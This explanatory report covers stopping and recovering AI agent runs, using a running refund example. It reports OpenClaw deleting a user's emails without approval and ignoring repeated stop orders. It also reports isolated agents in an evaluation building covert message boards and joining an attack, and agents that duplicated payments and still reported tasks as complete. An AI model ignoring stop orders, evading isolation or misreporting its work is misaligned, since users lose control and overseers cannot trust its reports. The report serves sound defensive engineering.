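Candea and Fox (2003) argued in *Crash-Only Software* that a program does not need a separate shutdown procedure. Power failures and software faults will eventually crash any system, so it has to be able to survive a crash anyway. If it can, a shutdown procedure only adds more code and more bugs. They proposed that crashing a program should be the only way to stop it, and that running its recovery procedure should be the only way to start it.

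This has two advantages for someone who needs to stop a run. The off switch sits outside the program and uses none of its code, so it works however badly the program is behaving. The recovery code also runs at every start, whereas in most systems it runs only after rare accidents, when a fault in it does the most harm.

Crashing can also be quicker than a clean shutdown. In what the authors called a casual comparison, they restarted three systems both ways and lost no important data. Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart with a clean shutdown and 48 with a crash, and the difference was similar for the other two systems. Their prototype, which restarted faulty components individually, completed 78% more requests under deliberately introduced faults than a version without those restarts. This result supports fast recovery, but the test did not compare crashing with an orderly stop.

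The design requires that every important piece of data be kept in a dedicated store that itself survives crashes, and that most requests be idempotent, meaning that repeating one has the same effect as making it once. Candea and Fox limited the proposal to systems that run many short tasks inside one data centre and under one administration, and they knew of no system that met all their conditions.

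The refund run spans three organisations, and a repeated refund request may pay the customer twice unless the payment service recognises the repeat. A crash-only system also restarts by itself, which suits a random fault. But a supervisor usually stops a run because it is doing the wrong thing, and automatic recovery would resume paying $110. The stop therefore has to include a lasting instruction not to restart.

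Recovery in today's agent software also looks too weak to serve as the only plan. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) covers 128 public reports of recovery mechanisms used in real runs of agent software. The run recovered fully in 19 of them and partly in 54, and recovery failed in 45. Resuming from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, worked fully in one case out of 27. Human approval and interruption led to full recovery in seven of 22 reports and failed in nine. Most of the reports came from bug trackers, where people write when something has broken, so these numbers are not failure rates. Supporters of crash-only design could also cite them as evidence for the theory, since Candea and Fox expected recovery code that seldom runs to fail.

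A company running the refund job has to prepare for crashes anyway, because the grace period can end in a forced stop. Whether it should also add an orderly stop depends on how much code that takes. Checking a flag before processing each customer takes a few lines, runs 200 times in every job and spares the company most of the repairs. Elaborate cleanup code is harder to justify. It runs only when someone cancels, so its faults can stay hidden until then, and a forced stop can interrupt it halfway.

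## How do you know that everything has stopped?

An agent may keep running after its user tells it to stop. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved, but it began deleting and archiving hundreds of them. Willison (2026) reproduced her post and described her screenshot, in which Yue typed "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing deletion commands. She could not stop it from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

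### Asking the model and stopping the harness

The same routine had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. Yue's real inbox was so large that OpenClaw compacted the transcript, replacing earlier messages with a summary. By her account, this removed her rule about waiting for approval. In an exchange published in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, and it answered that it did and had violated it. The answer is weak evidence that the rule had not been lost, because her question repeated it.

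The lost rule explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after she ordered the agent to stop. Her orders were new messages. Either they waited in a queue while the agent finished its turn, or the model received them and produced more deletion commands anyway. Both can happen whenever a stop order is only text for the model to read. An agent may even acknowledge the order and carry on, so *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) scores separately whether the agent mentions the halt and whether it issues no further commands.

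OpenClaw also had a stop command in its harness that works whatever the model outputs. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" would have triggered it, but her messages used other words. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version whose harness also recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The phrase must still be the whole message, and "Stop don't do anything" is not among the examples in the release notes. Someone in a hurry may not remember the exact wording, so a button is safer.

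The harness also has to check who is giving the order to stop. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let people trigger an agent's stop phrases without permission to command it. The same flaw in the refund run could let an outsider halt it between making a payment and recording it.

### What keeps running after the harness stops?

Killing every process worked for Yue because her agent ran on one computer. The refund run might use several machines, and even on one machine a harness can report a stop while work continues. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) interrupted a 30-second command in Crewroom, a harness Joshi had built. Crewroom immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to its end and took effect. The program then exited with the code for success.

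*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks by cancelling a run while a tool was working and recording whether the tool's effect still happened after the framework reported the cancellation. The effect still happened in all five Python frameworks when the tool ran on a separate thread. In three of them, the same tool written as asynchronous code stopped cleanly. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, the effect happened even with asynchronous code. A supervisor therefore cannot predict what a stop will do without knowing how each tool was written.

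*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared the stop controls of seven frameworks and protocols. In the table below, a synchronous tool is one that occupies its thread until it finishes.

| Software | What an operator can cancel | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, a protocol for giving tasks to other agents | One task at a time | The task, since cancellation may fail |
| MCP, a protocol for connecting models to tools | One request or task | The work, since the receiver may ignore the cancellation |
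| LangGraph | One run or many | A tool call that has already started |
| AutoGen | A run or the whole runtime | Synchronous tools and the current message |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A streamed run | Synchronous tools |
| Semantic Kernel | A group of agents or the whole runtime | Agents that have already received messages |
| CrewAI | Nothing | The run, until it finishes or reaches a time or step limit |

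Larger workflows have more places where work can continue after a stop. An agent can start subagents to handle parts of the job. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, these continue if the parent agent times out, and a command that the agent deliberately started in the background continues even after an explicit stop. In Temporal, a running activity can also continue after its workflow is terminated. However, an activity the workflow has not yet reached will never start, according to an answer on Temporal's forum in *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*

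Work that is waiting when the supervisor presses stop can still start later. A refund, for example, might be in a queue or due for a retry ten minutes after a network error. Joshi lists several ways this can happen. If the stop comes while the harness is waiting to retry, the harness may treat it as another failure and try again. An approval request may remain on the screen, so that a colleague who later clicks "allow" starts the action. A marker left by an earlier crash may make the harness resume work that a person had stopped the next time the harness starts. Even a forced stop can be temporary. Cloudflare's *Sub agents* documents a command that kills a subagent immediately but keeps its stored data, and the subagent restarts the next time any code calls it.

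Agents can also keep acting on bad information they received from an agent that has since stopped. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart home, where an assistant read a device schedule containing a wrong entry. When they blocked the schedule 15 seconds after the assistant started work, the assistant still sent 13 wrong commands to a lamp in each run, because the entry was already in its memory. Clearing the queue would have helped little, since the assistant had not yet issued most of those commands. If one agent calculated the refund amounts and another paid them, stopping only the first would leave the second paying the $110 refunds on its list.

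### Passing the stop to every worker

To reach all this work, the harness needs a list of the workers it has started and the workers they have started, which together form a tree. It should first refuse to start anything new, then pass the stop down each branch, cancel queued jobs and retries, and wait for each worker to confirm. If it only cancelled the workers on its list, it would miss any subagent that one of them started just after the list was made. A2A leaves this gap because it has no command to cancel everything, so the operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one by one.

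Blocking new work matters as much as ending existing work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during a cybersecurity evaluation used a shared software repository as a message board. Zhan and colleagues report that the company halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

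OpenClaw's current stop command follows most of this sequence. Typing /stop in the chat that started the work aborts that work, clears its queue and cancels its subagents and their descendants. The harness also withdraws pending deliveries of subagents' results, which could otherwise start the parent again under a new identifier. It then reports how many subagents stopped and how many did not, and it treats an incomplete stop as an error. A supervisor who sees "3 stopped, 1 failed" instead of just "stopped" knows to look for the fourth subagent.

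A worker that does not reply may have stopped, or its connection may have failed. Zhan and colleagues had this problem when they tested their containment system with 63 agents. The central program fell behind in reading the agents' activity logs, typically by half a minute or more. In 22 runs it never confirmed that it had contained the fault, and only one run had no faulty effects after the alarm. But the program marked the outcome as indeterminate instead of reporting success. The system worked much better at smaller scale, where the main tests showed no faulty effects after confirmed containment.

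### Withdrawing credentials

A supervisor can also stop an unresponsive worker by revoking its access. If the company revokes the key that the refund run uses at the payment service, the service will reject the run's next refund request, whichever machine sends it. Yue could probably have used her phone to stop the deletions by removing OpenClaw's access in her Google account settings. Similarly, when OpenClaw restarts, it refuses to continue its old work if the owner has changed the shared password or token since the interruption.

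Revoking a key works best if each run has its own. If several workflows share a key, revoking it stops all of them, and the company may hesitate to do that when it isn't sure anything is wrong. Some services also issue access tokens that stay valid until they expire, even after the key is revoked, so the company needs to know in advance how quickly a revocation takes effect.

In Zhan and colleagues' design, a program on each machine carries out actions for the agents, using credentials that the agents never receive. An operator can therefore withdraw one agent's permission to control one device without affecting anything else. However, the instruction to withdraw it takes time to arrive. At the busiest machine in their tests, the slowest commands took about 2.3 seconds, longer than the two seconds a refund takes in the running example.

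Revoking every key at once can also cause the damage the supervisor wants to prevent. A worker that has just paid a customer still needs database access to record the payment. The company should revoke the payment key first and leave the database key active until the worker has finished or a person has taken over its records.

### Refusing late work by its epoch

Suppose the supervisor now starts a corrected run that uses the same database. An old worker may still be active, so the database must be able to distinguish the two runs. The company can give each run an epoch, a number that increases whenever one run replaces another or a person takes over. The harness attaches this number to every write, and the database rejects any write with a number lower than the current one.

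Suppose the harness has divided the customers among four workers. One of them refunds customer 151, then loses its connection to the database before it can write the entry.

| Time | What happens | Entries without an epoch check | Entries with an epoch check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The worker refunds $110 and loses its connection | None | None |
| 10:01 | The supervisor stops the run and raises the epoch from 1 to 2 | None | None |
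| 10:10 | The supervisor finds the refund at the payment service and adds the missing entry | $110 | $110, marked epoch 2 |
| 10:12 | The worker reconnects and sends its own entry, marked epoch 1 | $110 twice | $110, because the database refuses the late entry |

Without the check, the customer's record shows $220 in refunds although the customer received only $110. The check keeps the record correct, and the refused write alerts the company that a worker was still running after the stop.

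For the check to work, the database must compare the epoch and save the entry in one indivisible step, or the epoch could rise between the comparison and the save. Zhan and colleagues' design prevents this by making each action and each stop command wait for the same lock, so an action either completes before the stop or fails the check. The stop must also raise the epoch in the database. If the database's epoch rose to 2 only with the new run's first write, the database would accept writes from the old run until then.

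An epoch check can also reject writes that the company needs. If the supervisor had not added the entry at 10:10, the database would have rejected the only record of a real payment. Whoever raises the epoch is therefore responsible for anything the old run left unfinished, which is easier to handle if the system keeps the contents of rejected writes.

Khan built a related check as a separate program called SoundGate. Every tool must get permission from it before acting. Once a person cancels a run, SoundGate refuses its further requests and discards any that are waiting for approval. It blocked the late effects in all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write. SoundGate uses a list of cancelled runs instead of a rising number, so someone has to cancel the old run explicitly.

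### Replacing a run inside the model server

Late output can also come from the server that runs the model. When a person redirects an agent, the harness normally aborts its request to the server and sends a new one. RETIRE, a system that NVIDIA researchers published in October 2026, applies epochs to this exchange. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 18 ordinary aborts without RETIRE on the open-source server vLLM. Software waiting for the output received 170 tokens, or pieces of text, from the abandoned requests after the switch, about nine per abort. That could be enough to complete a half-written refund request.

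Ordinary aborts can also delay the replacement request. A server processes the whole prompt before it produces any output, and may be unable to interrupt a long stretch of that work. In one test, the replacement waited 3.21 seconds for the old request to reach a point where the server could stop it.

RETIRE replaces a request in five stages:

1. **Advance:** The server raises the epoch. From then on it rejects output and results marked with the old number, including text already queued for delivery.
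2. **Fence:** It launches no more of the old work, brings what is running to a halt at the next safe point, and collects confirmation from each part of the system that it will write nothing more.
3. **Align:** It compares the old and new prompts and selects the finished computation that both can use, after checking that the old request can no longer change it.
4. **Resume:** The new request starts from that computation.
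5. **Reclaim:** The server frees the old request's remaining memory in the background.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the order as "revoke first, preserve second". If the server saved the shared computation before revoking the old request's authority, the old request could still alter that computation after the new one had begun to use it. Once the server has revoked that authority, it can clean up without hurrying, because nothing left over from the old request can reach the user or the new request.

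In the tests, RETIRE delivered no obsolete tokens and cut the 3.21-second wait to 0.13 seconds. The user saves less time than this, because the server must still process whatever is new in the prompt. In a separate experiment, the time from the change of plan to the first new token fell by a median of 17.1%, from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds. Used alone, stopping the old work faster reduced this time by 5.6%, and reusing computation reduced it by 10.3%. RETIRE was no faster than ordinary vLLM when the server's normal cache still held all the shared computation. When nobody interrupted, the extra checks slowed text generation by about 1%.

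The benefit was much larger when interruptions came in bursts. Zhang and colleagues took a month of records from coding agents and replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes, which contained 24 interruptions. With ordinary aborts, up to 22 abandoned requests were running at once, the server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine final requests produced any output. With RETIRE, the server delivered no obsolete tokens and all nine final requests produced output. The replay used artificial prompts with no shared text, so it tested how quickly the server stopped old work, not how well it reused computation.

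RETIRE controls only the model's output and the server's memory, and leaves outside actions to the harness. If the supervisor corrected the refund amount, RETIRE could keep the rest of an old $110 request from reaching the harness, but it could not recall a request that the harness had already passed to the payment service.

### Should the new run wait for the old one?

Restate, a company that makes software for long-running processes, recommends that agents wait for a cancelled task to finish its cleanup before starting a new one. In Restate's *Interrupt & Regenerate*, a new message from the user cancels the current task and any tasks it has started. The old task receives the cancellation at its next recorded step and then runs its cleanup code. Restate handles the messages in each conversation one at a time, so two quick corrections cannot both start a replacement.

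Waiting suits the refund run better than RETIRE's immediate switch. RETIRE abandons text, which needs no cleanup, but an abandoned refund may need an entry in the customer's record, and the old run is best placed to write it. The wait takes a few seconds. If the new run started at once, it might read the record before that entry existed and pay the customer again.

But the old task may never finish. Restate's sample code waits at most 30 seconds, and in the Python version the new task then starts even if the cleanup is incomplete, so the two tasks can overlap. The refund run could combine both approaches by blocking new refunds immediately, giving the old workers 30 seconds to complete their entries, and then raising the epoch before the corrected run starts. If a worker missed the deadline, the database would reject its late entries, and the supervisor would have to check that worker's last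 customer by hand.

### Systems that do not check epochs

An epoch protects only the systems that check it. The company can add a check to its own database, but it cannot make the payment service or the mail provider check its epochs. A surviving worker from the old run with a valid key could still pay customer 152, and the database would then reject the entry, leaving the payment unrecorded.

The company can close most of this gap by sending every payment and email through a gateway that checks the epoch and holds the only keys. This fails if any tool has another route to the outside. Khan therefore ran the Python frameworks in a restricted part of Linux from which they could connect only to SoundGate. When a tool tried to bypass SoundGate, the operating system blocked the connection and returned an error, which exposed the programmer's mistake. Files and memory that the tool shares with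 other programs need separate limits, because network restrictions do not cover them.

A gateway also cannot stop a request that the payment service has already accepted, so customer 84 may still be paid after every worker has stopped.

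## Was the interrupted action carried out?

When the supervisor stopped the refund run, the harness had sent the refund request for customer 84 but had not received a reply. This is an unknown outcome, meaning the caller cannot tell whether the action took effect. A dropped connection or a timeout, when the harness stops waiting for a reply, creates the same uncertainty.

### Five explanations for a missing reply

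Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, distinguishes five things that may have happened to such a request. For customer 84 they are:

| What happened to the request | Refunds visible now | Refunds in the end | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service never acts on it | None | None | Send the refund |
| The service paid, but the reply got lost | One | One | Add the entry, send the email |
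| The request is delayed and takes effect later | None | One | Wait, then add the entry |
| The service carried out part of it | Part | Part | Send only the rest |
| The network delivered it twice and the service paid both times | Two | Two | Record both, recover one |

A refund could be partly complete if the company splits it between a bank card and a gift voucher. A request that covers ten customers could also fail after the first five.

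The hardest cases to tell apart are a refund request that never takes effect and one that takes effect later, because the payment service shows no refund in either case when the supervisor checks. Issuing a new refund is correct in the first case but would pay the customer twice in the second.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three errors a company can make by guessing whether an interrupted refund went out. If it sends the refund again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the refund went out and marks the customer as finished, the customer may never get the money. If it assumes the refund went out and charges the customer $110 to reverse it, it may take money from someone who never received any. The paper counts this reversal as an error even if the refund did go out, because nobody knew that at the time.

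An interruption can also leave the outcome of a transaction shared between databases unknown, but the databases then run a recovery protocol that settles it. An outside payment service has no such protocol with its customers. According to Trofimov and Novikov, the outcome stays unknown until the service provides a way to resolve it. The service could store its replies, let customers check a request's status, let them safely repeat the request, or offer a reversal command that first checks whether the original request was carried out.

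### How cancelling can discard the evidence

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, whose newest version dates from 28 July 2026. Under MCP, a harness can ask the server to cancel a request by sending a notice with the request's number. The server should then stop the work and send no response, but it may ignore the notice if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. The harness gets no confirmation in any of these cases, and it should ignore any reply that arrives after it sends the notice.

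Each rule makes sense on its own, since a late reply could disrupt a program that has moved on, but together they can hide whether customer 84's refund was issued. If the payment service issues the refund half a second before the cancellation arrives, the harness discards the reply containing the refund's reference number, which is the best evidence the company could get. The rule to ignore late replies is a recommendation, so a harness can keep them out of the model's context and still save them in a log for the supervisor.

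When the harness talks to the server over HTTP, it cancels a request by closing the connection that would have carried the reply. The harness then has no reply to save and may not know whether the action was carried out. The server must treat every disconnection as a cancellation, so a network fault can cause the same uncertainty even when nobody has pressed stop. A timeout can too, because a harness that stops waiting should also cancel.

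The July version removed a client's ability to reconnect after a fault and collect the messages it had missed. Now a broken connection loses the request, and the client must issue it again as a new request with a new number. Reissuing the request is harmless for a balance lookup but risky for a refund.

MCP does not guarantee that a tool will recognise a repeated request. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that the protocol does not itself enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it. A server can label a tool as idempotent, but the label is only a hint. Trofimov and Novikov examined how 98,291 tools on servers in MCP's official registry used such labels, and found that the labels cannot fully express any of the guarantees needed for safe recovery.

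An official MCP extension for longer jobs lets the server return a handle that the client can use later to check the job's status. For customer 84, this would work only if the client had received the handle before the supervisor pressed stop.

### Checking before trying again

The natural remedy is to check whether the action took effect before repeating it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, make this check with a software layer between the agent and its tools. After an ambiguous reply, the layer queries the outside system and classifies the intended result as present, absent or unknown. It repeats the action only if the result is absent.

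They tested the layer on simulated office tasks, such as activating a customer's account and sending one welcome message. When faults were frequent, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% to 20%. This comparison somewhat overstates the layer's benefit, because the other agent was told to retry without checking. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that checked and then retried. The layer also can't prevent a duplicate if its check reads outdated information.

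Li proved that checking has a more basic limit. Suppose the harness stops waiting for a reply at time $t_0$, the payment service cannot recognise repeated requests, and a new refund takes up to $\lambda$ to appear in its records. The service may never act on the request, or it may act on it at $t_0+\delta$. Any recovery policy that relies only on what it can observe, and always completes the refund within a time $T$ in the first case, will pay the customer twice in the second case whenever $\delta > T+\lambda$.

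The proof is short:

1. If the service never acts on the original request, the policy can complete the refund only by sending it again. It therefore does so at some point before $t_0+T$.
2. If the original is merely delayed by more than $T+\lambda$, every check up to that point also shows no refund.
3. The policy has then observed exactly the same things in both situations, so it sends the refund again in both.
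4. The delayed original takes effect as well, and the customer has two refunds.

A more capable model would have the same problem, because the information it would need does not exist yet. The company has two other options. The first is to accept that some refunds will stay unresolved, since the proof covers only policies that always finish the job. The second requires a known limit, $\Delta$, on how late a request can take effect, which few services publish. With that limit, the company can wait until $t_0+\Delta+\lambda$ and check once. If the payment service guaranteed that nothing takes effect more than a minute after the harness stops waiting, and its records lagged by at most two minutes, the company would know after three minutes whether the refund had gone through.

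### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries out the request at most once, even if it is repeated. The harness might send the key "refund-job-7-customer-84" with its first request for a refund. The service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without making another payment.

Li's second proof shows that this is enough. If the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and continues an interrupted batch from where it stopped, the harness can keep sending the request with the same key until it receives a reply. Every copy carries that key, including a delayed original and any copy the network delivers twice, so at most one takes effect. Repeating the request until a reply arrives ensures that at least one does. The method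 therefore works in all five cases, and the harness doesn't need to determine which one occurred.

An idempotency key prevents duplicate actions only if the service enforces it. *Nexus* (2026) describes a test in which a harness setting marked an operation as safe to repeat, but the service ignored keys, and six runs produced six duplicates.

The first request must also have carried the same key. Adding a key only to the second attempt, or using a different one, gives no protection (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026, *RetryBench*). Services may also delete old keys. In the scenario tested in *RetryBench*, the service kept them for 24 hours. With that limit, a supervisor who stopped the refund run on Friday could not safely repeat the request on Monday.

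The key also has to stay the same from one run to the next. Mansoor and colleagues calculate theirs from the agent's identifier, the action, its details and the time period. If a new agent took over the job the next day, this formula would give customer 84 a different key. A key based only on the job and the customer avoids this problem, which can also arise when a paused run resumes.

Liu and colleagues reduce all this to a rule for when an agent may retry:

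$$\text{retry allowed} = \text{protected by the original key} \;\lor\; \forall w \in W:\ \text{ended}(w) \land \text{no effect}(w)$$

$W$ is the set of situations that fit the available evidence. Without a valid key, a retry is justified only if the first attempt has ended without effect in every situation in $W$. An agent that retries without proof of this breaks the rule, even if it happens to pay only once.

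Models do not always follow the rule when they choose the key themselves. Liu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the correct key and clearly told them that no other key would work. GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the correct key in only 10 of 40 trials and the invalid one in 11. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", Luna used the correct key 39 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no mistakes under any label. The harness can avoid this risk by storing the key and attaching it automatically.

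### What do agents do after a missing reply?

Li built a test called Limbo to measure how agents handle these cases. It simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Agents carry out tasks such as charging several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. During a task, Limbo can make a request time out, arrive late, take effect twice or fail in several other ways. The agent sees the same timeout whether or not the request took effect. It can check the service's records, wait, or ask a simulated operator, who answers after 15 simulated minutes.

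Limbo also keeps a ledger of every effect that actually happened. Ordinary code grades the agent against this ledger, so neither the agent's report nor another model's evaluation affects the score. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later. The study covered 25,930 trials with nine models, and part of it ran in three commercial or open-source harnesses.

When a reply was lost, the six strongest models checked the records, found that the action had taken effect and moved on, so they duplicated only 0.5% of these actions. They duplicated 56% when the request arrived late and 74% when the network delivered it twice. A double delivery gives the agent no warning because the service reports success.

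An agent can duplicate an action even if it checks before retrying. In one trial, Claude Opus 5.5 posted a product announcement on LinkedIn and received a timeout. It listed the recent posts, posted the announcement again, then finished the job and reported it as completed. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt. GPT-6 Astra faced the same delay in the same task, but it asked the operator instead of posting again and ended with a single post.

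Waiting without a known limit did not help either. In 123 trials with late requests, the agent waited at least a minute before repeating the action, and all 123 ended in a duplicate. Most of these agents waited for the delay the service documented for its records. They counted it from the error message, but the request had not yet taken effect, so the records still did not show the action.

Being able to check whether an action took effect can lead to more duplicates, because a check that cannot show delayed requests gives false confidence. After a fault in which the action did take effect, the strongest models duplicated 28% of the actions that had no key but could be checked in up-to-date records. They duplicated only 13% when the service offered no way to check, because they usually asked the operator.

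Li then compared two methods, waiting and keys, on requests that arrived late. In the waiting tests, the software held back any repeat until a set time had passed, then checked the records. Every request was 90 seconds late in one version, while the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours in the other.

| Method | One effect only, 90-second delay | One effect only, varying delay | Average time per task, varying delay |
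|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available for every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys attached automatically | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting worked very well when the limit was short and known, even better than keys. When delays varied, waiting an hour was not long enough for about a fifth of the requests. The success rates depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any finite wait fails if a request can arrive after it ends.

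Across a wider set of faults, offering a key for every action cut the share of trials with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agents used the keys in 98% of trials without being told to. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, for example by adding "-retry1". None of the 432 repeats of a late request with its original key created a duplicate.

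Software around the model can also do harm. Many programs automatically repeat a request after a timeout without informing the model. In one test, these retries lowered the share of trials with exactly the intended effects from 72% to 50%, so a company should turn them off for any payment that has no key. In another test, a protective layer displayed a notice that it would check before any repeat. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often, and its rate of duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the layer could not detect delayed requests either.

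The agents rarely noticed their mistakes. In 90% of the trials that contained a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

Li introduced the faults deliberately, so these figures show how agents respond after a fault, not how often real services lose or delay requests. The tasks also included an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates after late requests rose from 58% to 71% among the six models compared. Newer models may ask for help more often, but they face the same limit on what a check can reveal.

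### Choosing the next step from the evidence

After an unknown outcome, an agent can query the service, wait, retry, continue with other steps, compensate for a finished step, or hand the case to a person. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the agent should choose among these options. The choices affect each other. Waiting for customer 84 could use up the time left for other refunds, and a charge to reverse the refund could time out and create a second unknown outcome.

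Their system keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far, and each new observation removes some of them. Before any action, a safety check blocks it if it would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate payment, in any situation still on the list. A planner then chooses among the permitted actions, using estimates of how likely each situation is. The safety check ignores these estimates, so an action stays blocked even if the situation in which it would cause a violation is unlikely.

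The system certifies a job as complete only if the job is complete in every situation the evidence still allows and no delayed effect can spoil it. Even if customer 84 has received the refund, the system leaves the case open when the evidence also fits a delayed request.

Zhu and colleagues tested the approach with two fairly small open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 simulated cases each. Each model attempted every case twice, once with only the evidence and once with the planner's recommended next action as well. The models reached certified completion in 30 of 58 attempts with the recommendations and 9 of 58 without them. The safety check was active in both conditions and blocked 123 unsafe proposals when the models had recommendations and 317 when they did not.

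The experiment does not isolate the value of planning ahead, because it did not test whether the models would have done just as well with recommendations from a few fixed rules or with a plain list of the permitted actions. A separate experiment without language models suggests that simple rules would achieve much of the same result. Fixed rules and the planner each completed 28 of 37 cases. The planner took about 9.5 seconds of computing time to make its choices, compared with about 0.14 seconds for the rules, and saved a small amount in simulated fees.

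The gains were also limited to eight of the 19 types of task, and the two groups tied on the rest. The planner started with a complete list of the delays and failures that the simulated services could produce. A company rarely knows that much about its payment provider. If its list omitted a possible delay, the safety check could approve a duplicate refund.

For the refund run, the results support using a short set of fixed rules in ordinary code, which the harness can apply the same way every time and the supervisor can read in advance.

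### A decision procedure for customer 84

The company can settle customer 84's refund in six steps:

1. Check whether the request left the harness. If the log shows that the harness never sent it, the company owes customer 84 a refund like everyone after them. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, separates "no dispatch" from "no effect" for this reason. The harness's log can prove that it sent nothing, but only the payment service can prove that a request it did send had no effect. The harness must write its log entry before it sends the request, or a crash between the two would make a sent request look unsent.
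2. Mark the refund as unknown and block any other refund to this customer. Hold the record entry and the email, and save any late reply. Keep the $110 reserved in the job's budget, because the money may already be gone. Once the supervisor has corrected the amounts, the other 116 refunds can continue, since none of them depends on this one.
3. Ask the payment service about the refund, using its key or reference number if possible. A search by customer and amount could find an older refund by mistake. If the service shows one completed refund, enter the amount it actually paid. If it shows two refunds or only part of one, record what is there and work out the correction separately.
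4. If the service shows nothing, look for proof that nothing will happen later. A final status of "failed" for this request is enough if the service guarantees that it cannot still take effect. A published time limit also works, provided the company waits for the limit and for any lag in the records before checking again. With either kind of proof, the company can send the correct refund as a new request.
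5. If there is no such proof but the first request carried a key that is still valid, consider the amount. If $110 is what the company owes customer 84, send exactly the same request again with the same key.
6. If none of this applies, leave the refund unresolved and give the case to a person who can contact the payment provider. That person needs the original request, the time the harness sent it, the results of every check and a clear warning not to pay again yet.

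An override differs from an ordinary network fault at the fifth step. After a network fault, the company still wants the payment to go through. Here the supervisor stopped the run because the amounts looked wrong. If the service never made the payment, repeating the request with its key could make it now.

The supervisor also can't safely send $100 under a new key, because the $110 request might still arrive and the customer would receive both. Reusing the old key for the $100 request may solve this. Like the payment company Stripe, Li's simulated billing service rejects a key that arrives again with different details. Under that rule, the $100 request goes through only if the $110 request has not arrived, and the service rejects the $110 request if it arrives later. If the service rejects the $100 request, the company knows that the $110 request arrived and can ask what happened to it. The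 company should try this in the provider's test system first, because services may treat a reused key differently.

Suppose the company owes customer 84 a refund of $100 and the supervisor stops the run at 10:00. The payment service publishes the same limits as in the earlier example, one minute for delayed requests and two minutes for its records. The first query, at 10:01, shows no refund. The supervisor waits and queries again at 10:03, and the service shows a refund of $110. The company has therefore paid 84 customers a total of $9,240. It adds the missing entry for $110 and holds the email until it decides what to do about the extra $10. If the supervisor had trusted the first query and sent a new refund of $100, customer 84 would have received $210.

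## How can finished steps be undone?

After settling customer 84, the company still has 83 customers whose refunds, entries and emails went out with amounts that look wrong. It can undo finished steps by rollback or compensation. Rollback restores a stored earlier state, as if nobody had made the later changes. Compensation takes a new action that offsets the old one, such as charging a customer $10 after refunding $10 too much.

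A rollback has to cover every system whose records must agree. The company can restore its own database but not the payment service, so rolling back the 83 entries would leave $9,130 in payments with no record in the database.

### Rewinding files in coding agents

The most familiar form of rollback for AI agents is the rewind command in coding assistants. Anthropic suggests using Claude Code's version to recover from mistakes or to try another approach without losing the starting point. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes a similar feature that lets the user restore the conversation, the code or both. If the user restores only the code, the conversation still describes edits that no longer exist, and the model may build on them.

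Neither product restores files that the agent changed with shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, the company's kit for building agents tracks only the changes an agent makes through three tools: Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. If the agent edits a file with the shell command `sed -i`, the kit saves no copy. CodeBuddy's examples of untracked commands include `rm`, which deletes files, so a rewind may not restore a file the agent deleted this way.

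A partial rewind can also leave files that don't work together. Suppose an agent rewrites the refund script with the Edit tool, then renames the script's settings file with a shell command. Rewinding restores the old script but doesn't undo the rename, so the script looks for the settings file under its old name and fails. Knight Capital's staff made a similar mistake when they reverted the code but not the flag that worked with it.

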